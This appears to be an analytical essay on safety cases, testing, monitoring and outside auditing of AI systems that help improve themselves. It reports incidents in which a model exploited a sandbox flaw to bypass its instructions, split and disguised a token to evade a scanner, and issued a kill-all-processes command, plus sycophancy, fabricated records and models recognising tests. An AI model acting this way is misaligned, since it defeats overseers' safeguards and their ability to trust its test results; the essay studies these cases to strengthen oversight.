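5. If a new problem undermines the case, such as a security flaw, a prepared plan pauses every affected run.

The separate vetoes are the strongest part of this design. A research head may be both responsible for a run and one of its reviewers, but the head of safety can still stop the run alone. However, all the reviewers work for the same company, and they all have something to lose from a delay.

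The invented company's safety case for fine-tuning a successor might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rarely rewards cheating | Reviewers found no cheating in 300 high-scoring attempts | The attempts were a random sample from every kind of task | A new way of cheating |
| The model can't reach the internet | Red-teamers found no route out in two weeks | They had network plans and a checkpoint as capable as the one in training | A changed firewall, or a more capable checkpoint |
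| The company would stop serious misbehaviour in time | The monitor caught 59 of 59 staged incidents, and the stop order worked each time | Other staff wrote the incidents after the team had tuned the monitor | A model whose reasoning reveals less |

The third column matters because evidence alone often supports less than the claim. Finding no cheating in 300 attempts shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5%). If the run rewards a million attempts, almost 10,000 of them could still be cheats. The company therefore has to either argue that this many wouldn't teach the model to cheat or take a much larger sample.

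In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found that one published template for AI includes evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

Their main criticism is that developers tend to build the safety case too late. In aerospace, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the aircraft leaves service. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because the test planes didn't crash. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI mostly justify deployment after the model is finished, on the grounds that testers found nothing wrong with it. Such a case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They also object to a proposal for separate safety cases for different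 parts of development, such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

OpenAI's guidelines address some of this. They apply before and during a run, and the dissent report helps prevent a document that only confirms what its writers want. But they cover only reinforcement learning, not the earlier choice of architecture and training data, or internal and external deployment. The company could end up with several separate arguments and nobody responsible for how they fit together.

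The evidence is also hard to interpret. OpenAI combines fixed tests, observations of models doing real work, and auditor agents that vary tasks to provoke misbehaviour. It plans to make the auditor agents' results a core part of its safety cases. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records. Fixed tests may give a misleading rate of misbehaviour, because a model can notice that it is being tested. In one study, such models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, the opposite of what OpenAI expected. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often one would misbehave.

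### Cases from 2025 and 2026

An early failure at the last stage came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The following month, the company explained that its automated tests had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

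One change in the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. People often like flattery, so the trial with real users partly measured the same user approval that the training had pushed too far. A larger canary release would probably have increased OpenAI's misplaced confidence in the update. The expert testers' doubts should have carried more weight because they were measuring something other than user approval.

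OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a fault found during internal deployment of a model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Existing tests had not revealed how the model behaved when something blocked it. On one task, its instructions were to post results only to Slack, but the task's public rules called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then made the submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

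On another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them when its program ran. It wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner. None of these steps looked alarming enough on its own to trigger a block.

OpenAI paused internal access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reads whole sessions. When it replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. That rating was generous for one of the missed actions, a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill, which did no damage only because it timed out.

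Limited internal use exposed the fault before customers had the model. Employees, like customers after a full release, run many more sessions than a test suite does, so they are more likely to encounter a rare fault. But internal use also tests the model on live systems, and this model had already published something outside the company. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the weeks that followed. It published this account in July, the same month as the Hugging Face attack. That attack began in research evaluations, so stronger safeguards at one stage had not protected another.

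In September 2026, OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra at the external gate. It had planned to release the model in October but held it back because the model didn't reliably stay within the scope of its tasks, a fault that ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also mentions. This is good evidence that the company will delay a product over a behavioural fault, even without a public accident involving that model. It is weaker evidence about the earlier stages, since withholding a model from customers doesn't by itself stop employees from using it. OpenAI's later system cards for GPT-6.2 describe tests of whether agents bypass explicit refusals, attack systems outside their task or exceed their permissions.

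### What outsiders can check

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi and ITPro give the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Time and access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports |
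| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, test results and safety-case documents | Findings, except those on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
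| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its researchers work at OpenAI with its own analysis platform | General findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Readers would then know that something was missing, though they might never learn what the problem was.

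Critics argue that all this falls well short of what Altman promised. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him, said OpenAI was quietly walking back the pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

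The critics are right about the pledge, since an employee could read Slack and talk to any colleague. But METR can choose its own priorities within the largest training run, so it can learn far more than an outsider could from a finished product. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is a more serious gap. An assessor could confirm that a safety case is convincing without learning whether anyone paused a run when the case required it.

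Time also limits what assessors can find. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. It also recommends that the assessments cover the security controls and permissions of agents inside the company, which are not the main subject of any of OpenAI's four agreements.

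These agreements are voluntary, and OpenAI can decide not to renew them. Illinois law will require outside audits from 2028. How much these audits reveal will depend on what the auditors can inspect. An auditor who sees only a company's safety case can judge whether its argument makes sense. With access to the scheduler's job records, the alert log and the registry, the auditor could also check which weights the company used, when it started using them and whether a run stopped after an unanswered alert.

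## Whether inspecting and measuring every part makes self-modification safer

Records of this kind let an auditor reconstruct what a company did. They also support an argument that an improvement loop is safer when people can inspect and measure every part of it:

1. The company records every change, so people can trace a fault to the change that caused it.
2. It measures every version in the same way, so people can compare the new version with the old one.
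3. It keeps the changeable parts separate, so people can undo one change without losing the others.
4. People can therefore notice early that the loop is going wrong, and stop it before it does much harm.

The conclusion depends on the unstated assumptions that someone looks at the records, that the tests cover the kind of harm that occurs, and that the harm builds up slowly enough for people to react.

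Even so, the argument is strong as a comparison with ordinary agent software. Nakajima argues that self-modification there is dangerous because it is invisible and irreversible, and good records remove much of that danger. Suppose customers complain that the coding agent has begun to delete comments from their code, and the company has promoted 64 versions since the last one known to be free of the fault. Engineers test the version halfway along. If it deletes comments, the fault began in that version or an earlier one, and otherwise it began later. Each test halves the range, so six tests find the change, provided the fault persisted once it appeared. If the company had overwritten its old versions, it couldn't run these tests and would have to guess which change caused the fault.

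Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI work can be easier to audit than human work, because agents produce logs, written reasoning and internal activity that a company can inspect. A company can also monitor agents continuously, which human staff wouldn't accept.

### Drexler's case for improvement in the open

The fullest version of the argument, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), predates the systems it now applies to. Drexler was responding to a common picture of the danger, in which a single agent rewrites itself until it far surpasses people and the whole process is hidden inside it. He argued that AI can improve quickly without such an agent. Ordinary research already improves AI through many loosely connected activities, such as inventing training methods, building components and testing them. Software can take over these jobs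 one at a time while the process stays visible and the tools that build AI systems stay separate from the systems they build.

This arrangement gives people several ways to keep control. They can test a component alone and hold it fixed while others change. They can limit the information each component has, and a component can't pass on information it lacks, however it encodes its messages. They can also have independent systems compete to find faults in a proposal.

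Drexler didn't think this had to slow research down. People may delay the loop if they take part in it, but they can set its goals or monitor it from outside. He also doubted that companies would want the hidden version, because any technology good enough to build a self-rewriting agent would also speed up open development, where engineers can test and replace parts.

Most loops today look more like Drexler's picture than the one he was responding to, although the Hyperagents system moved toward the latter by merging the agent that does the task with the agent that edits it. Two of his assumptions have held up less well. He expected basic research to have little direct effect on the world, so the risks would come mainly from applications, but the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from research evaluations. He also expected broad ability to come from many specialised systems. In *Reframing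 Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, his own review of the report, he conceded that language models put broad ability into a single system, which undercut part of his case "significantly (but not decisively)".

Drexler replied that developers still adapt a general model to narrow roles, and needn't give it a lasting memory or contact with other models. But his independent checks need models that fail in different ways. If the hypothetical company uses one model to propose changes, judge them and monitor the results, the three parts listed in its registry share a point of failure.

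He had also warned in 2019 that a set of harmless services might together behave like a dangerous agent, and that people could use such services to build one. Testing each service separately wouldn't reveal the first problem.

### How the parts compare

The argument works much better for some artifacts than for others. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Part | Can people read a change? | Can they measure its effect? | Can they reverse it? |
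|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | High: it is plain text | Medium: small effects need many tasks, and instructions interact | High: restore the old file |
| Tool | High: usually short code | High for whether it works, medium for how the agent uses it | Medium: restoring it doesn't recall what it sent or deleted |
| Harness code | Medium: two harmful lines can hide in a long change | Medium: it affects every task, and perhaps the logs too | High, if logs and permissions sit outside it |
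| Training data | Medium: each example is readable, but there may be millions | Low until a model trains on it | High before training, low afterwards |
| Scheduler | High for a formula, low for a learned model | High: engineers can replay old jobs in a simulator | High: the main loss is computing time |
| Verifier | High for a program, low for a model judge | Medium: it needs cases with trusted answers | Low: restoring it doesn't undo its past approvals |
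| Weights | Low: the change is billions of numbers | Medium: good for common skills, poor for rare or hidden behaviour | High for the file, low once other models have learned from its output |

A fault can move down the table, from data to weights. Someone could spot a misleading training example by reading it, but once a model has trained on it, the fault is somewhere in the weights. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) warn that developers may never detect such a flaw, and that removing it means retraining. The company should therefore put most of its review effort into data and verifiers before a training run, while the change is still readable and easy to reverse.

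### People can store weights without understanding them

Comparing hashes can prove that two sets of weights differ, but it can't show how the two models will behave. This is the most serious gap in the argument, because changing a successor's weights has wider effects than any other change.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what computations happen inside a model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. When the model added 36 and 59, it used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit. But when they asked the model for its method, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. A reviewer who relied on that explanation would have misunderstood how the model added the numbers. The tracing gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the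 prompts they tried.

Someone reviewing new weights mostly wants to know how they differ from the old ones. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial way to measure this. It compares a model's internal activity when the model shows a trait, such as flattery, with its activity when it doesn't, and uses the difference to define a direction. How far fine-tuning moved a model along that direction predicted how much the trait would grow. The invented company could add this check to its gates for a successor, but only for traits that someone has thought to name.

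Access to a model's internals seems to help. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the goal. The fourth could only send the model questions and did not find it. However, much of the advantage came from the training data, and the teams had reason to expect there was something to find.

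OpenAI's activation probes show that reading internal activity can take little enough compute for daily use, though the probes may miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. These methods give a reviewer useful warnings about a new model, but they don't provide anything like a readable list of changes. Bodkin and colleagues accept this limit in their proposal for auditing researchers, where they don't expect anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour.

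The best reply is that people can control a system without understanding how it works inside. A model that has no password for the registry can't log in to it, whatever its weights contain. Drexler relied heavily on limits of this kind, and they work for models of any design. But a more capable model is better at finding passwords that someone left behind, so sandboxes and permissions have to become stronger as models become more capable, because interpretability can't yet make up for weak ones.

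### What nobody measures can drift

Selecting versions by test score creates no pressure to preserve anything the tests don't measure. Suppose the company measures whether repairs work but not whether customers' engineers can understand them, and promotes 50 versions a year. If clarity changes at random by about 1 point with each promotion, it will typically end the year about 7 points (√50 ≈ 7) higher or lower. If shorter, more cryptic repairs tend to score better, clarity will instead fall with each promotion. A loss of 0.5% per promotion is too small to notice, but 50 of them add up to a loss of 22% (1 − 0.995⁵⁰).

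Chan and colleagues point out that safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure, particularly if models hide misbehaviour. A loop works best on things that a program can score, so it may improve an agent's capability faster than its safety, even if the company wants both equally.

Drexler partly answered this by arguing that strong optimisation for a limited task narrows a system's behaviour, because time and memory spent on anything else are wasted. This is true if the score penalises that waste. But optimisation removes only what doesn't raise the score. A system that is very focused on its score, as the agents in the July incident were, may still do things the developer objects to.

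A better reply is to keep some measurements out of the loop's reach and to look for changes that nobody predicted. Every few months, the company could give its engineers unlabelled repairs from the current version and from one a year old, and ask them to describe any differences. An open question can reveal a trait that no test covers. If several engineers say the newer repairs are hard to follow, the company can write a test for clarity. The engineers will still miss anything that doesn't show in the repairs they read.

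### Models can recognise a test

Comparing old and new versions also assumes that a candidate behaves the same in testing as in use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents using tools, which is the kind of work an improvement loop tests.

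In September 2025, Anthropic reported that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test. The figure includes only suspicions the model put into words. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved more in some cases, so its good results had partly depended on recognising the test.

Developers have since replaced these models with more capable ones. Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that frontier models increasingly recognise evaluations and adjust their behaviour, so the 2025 figures are probably too low for current models. How this recognition affects behaviour is harder to predict, since OpenAI found in one study that its models respected warnings less often in tests than in real use.

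A gate could need many more tests to catch an agent that recognises when it is being tested. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of suitable situations, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. It will then misbehave in only 1% of tests, so testers need 299 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing misbehaviour at least once, compared with 59 if it recognised none. Selection could make this worse. If another candidate misbehaves just as often in real use but recognises only half of the tests, it will misbehave in 2.5% of them, and a gate that selects the lower rate will favour the candidate that is better at spotting tests.

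Copies of real jobs are harder to recognise as tests than invented jobs are, so the trial on copied traffic helps here too. The company can also test its monitors rather than the model's intentions. Chan and colleagues propose oversight red-teaming, in which testers instruct a model to sabotage research or tamper with results and count how often the normal safeguards catch it. Because the testers ask for the misbehaviour, it matters less whether the model knows it is being tested. The result still depends on the model trying its best at the sabotage or tampering, and it doesn't estimate how often a model would misbehave unasked.

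### There are more records than people can read

A complete record doesn't make a system safer if no one has time to read it. Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the months up to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no visible sign of AI use, the same share as before. But reviewers' comments per line fell to 46% of the 2024 level for changes with no visible sign of AI use, and to 36% for changes with visible AI use.

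Multiplying the growth in code by either rate puts the total number of comments close to or somewhat above the old total. On this rough estimate, reviewers are doing about as much work as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. The figures are weak evidence about the large laboratories, whose code isn't public, and clearer code might need fewer comments. But people inside the laboratories describe the same trend. The paper quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

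Models therefore have to check other models' work. If one checker misses 10% of faults, adding a second that fails independently reduces that to 1%, but adding a second copy of the same model may barely reduce it. The company should use different models where it can, and plant known faults to measure how many get past both checkers.

Bodkin and colleagues also want to keep some human understanding, and propose a gate that tests the researchers. An auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to the training method, and calls in the people responsible at short notice. They have to explain its design, code and development without help from AI. For each important question, at least one of them must give a good answer. If they fail, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until someone understands it.

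Auditing a random sample of the work is enough to find widespread ignorance. If nobody understands a quarter of the work, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one example (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If the share is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. No laboratory has tried the scheme, and staff under pressure might learn to give convincing answers about work they don't understand.

The invented company has an easier task because it promotes at most two of its 64 weekly candidates, and an engineer can study two changes properly. The company can therefore promote only changes that an engineer understands, and let models read the rest. This doesn't cover what a rejected candidate does while it runs, so the company still needs the sandbox.

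### A safer loop is also a faster one

Nearly everything in this infrastructure also speeds up self-modification. The registry saves engineers from rebuilding old versions, the scheduler makes experiments cheaper, and a reliable rollback encourages people to release sooner. A company that builds all of it for safety may end up changing its systems far more often.

Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research expects automated research to leave less time to deal with every other AI risk. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he argues that going slowly matters most when the most extreme risks emerge. The article cites interview research suggesting that AI progress could become two to 20 times faster, a range too wide to plan around.

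Speed also makes it harder for people to stop a bad course early. If the company needs a month to notice a subtle fault, a loop that promotes two versions a week will have built about nine more on top of the faulty one. A loop ten times faster will have built about 87. Drexler is right that monitoring needn't slow a loop, but if people notice and decide no faster than before, a faster loop will have built more versions by the time they act.

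Supporters of measurement reply that a company can't slow down selectively unless it knows what it is running. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), by the policy institute IFP, proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. Above a threshold, companies would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety work or into wider use of existing models. To do this, they would need records of each computing job. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, compares such proposals to adding pedals and sensors to a car, which would make it easier to slow down in a crisis.

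The comparison is fair, but brakes also let people drive faster, and competing companies have a strong reason to speed up. Unless the company limits how often it promotes changes, the infrastructure could easily increase the total risk while making each change safer. The company can base that limit on how quickly it finds faults. If planted faults take a month to come to light, it could allow no more than ten promotions a month, and raise the limit only after it gets quicker at finding them.

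### Who sees the measurements

Nearly all the people who, on this argument, can stop a bad course currently work for the company concerned. Sarma and colleagues found in October 2026 that the laboratories don't report systematically on automation. They also point out that research agents have an insider's access to code, data and models, so an attacker who took control of one could subtly influence later systems. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice that influence.

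Hyperdimensional argues that AI already improves faster than most people can follow, so outsiders might not notice even a large acceleration. Some companies voluntarily publish internal figures, as Anthropic did in *When AI builds itself*, but they can also stop publishing or leave out the years that look bad.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures and suggest who should collect them. These five bear most directly on the safety argument:

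| Measure | What it would show | Suggested route |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in major research decisions | Whether people still choose what to train and release | Company survey, then a confidential report to government |
| Defects in AI-produced work, by amount of review | Whether the review is good enough | Company tracking |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | Confidential report to government |
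| How computing power is divided | Whether more of it goes to AI doing research | Confidential report, plus outside estimates |
| Actions that agents may take without approval | How much authority people have handed over | Company list, updated regularly |

The measures are more useful together, because more AI involvement in major decisions might be harmless if defects were falling but alarming if they were rising. The defect measure comes closest to directly tracking what Chan and colleagues call the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves.

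IFP generally favours public disclosure over confidential reports. It argues that the leading companies already know most of the industry-wide technical figures, so publishing them would reveal little to those companies. But it wants companies to release data on automation voluntarily, and would limit legal requirements to risk management, serious incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

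Voluntary publication leaves a gap, because a company would most like to withhold the figures that show its oversight falling behind. CSET notes that existing transparency laws don't focus on the automation of AI research. Requiring companies to report a few measures confidentially, such as defects and subversion attempts, would fit the evidence better than relying on voluntary publication alone. The measures would need strict definitions, because otherwise a company could improve its figures by looking for fewer incidents.

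According to IFP, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced that month, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those that occur during internal use. They would also have to send the Department of Commerce regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The government would then need people who can understand the reports, and IFP recommends 184 staff and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the department that would do much of this work.
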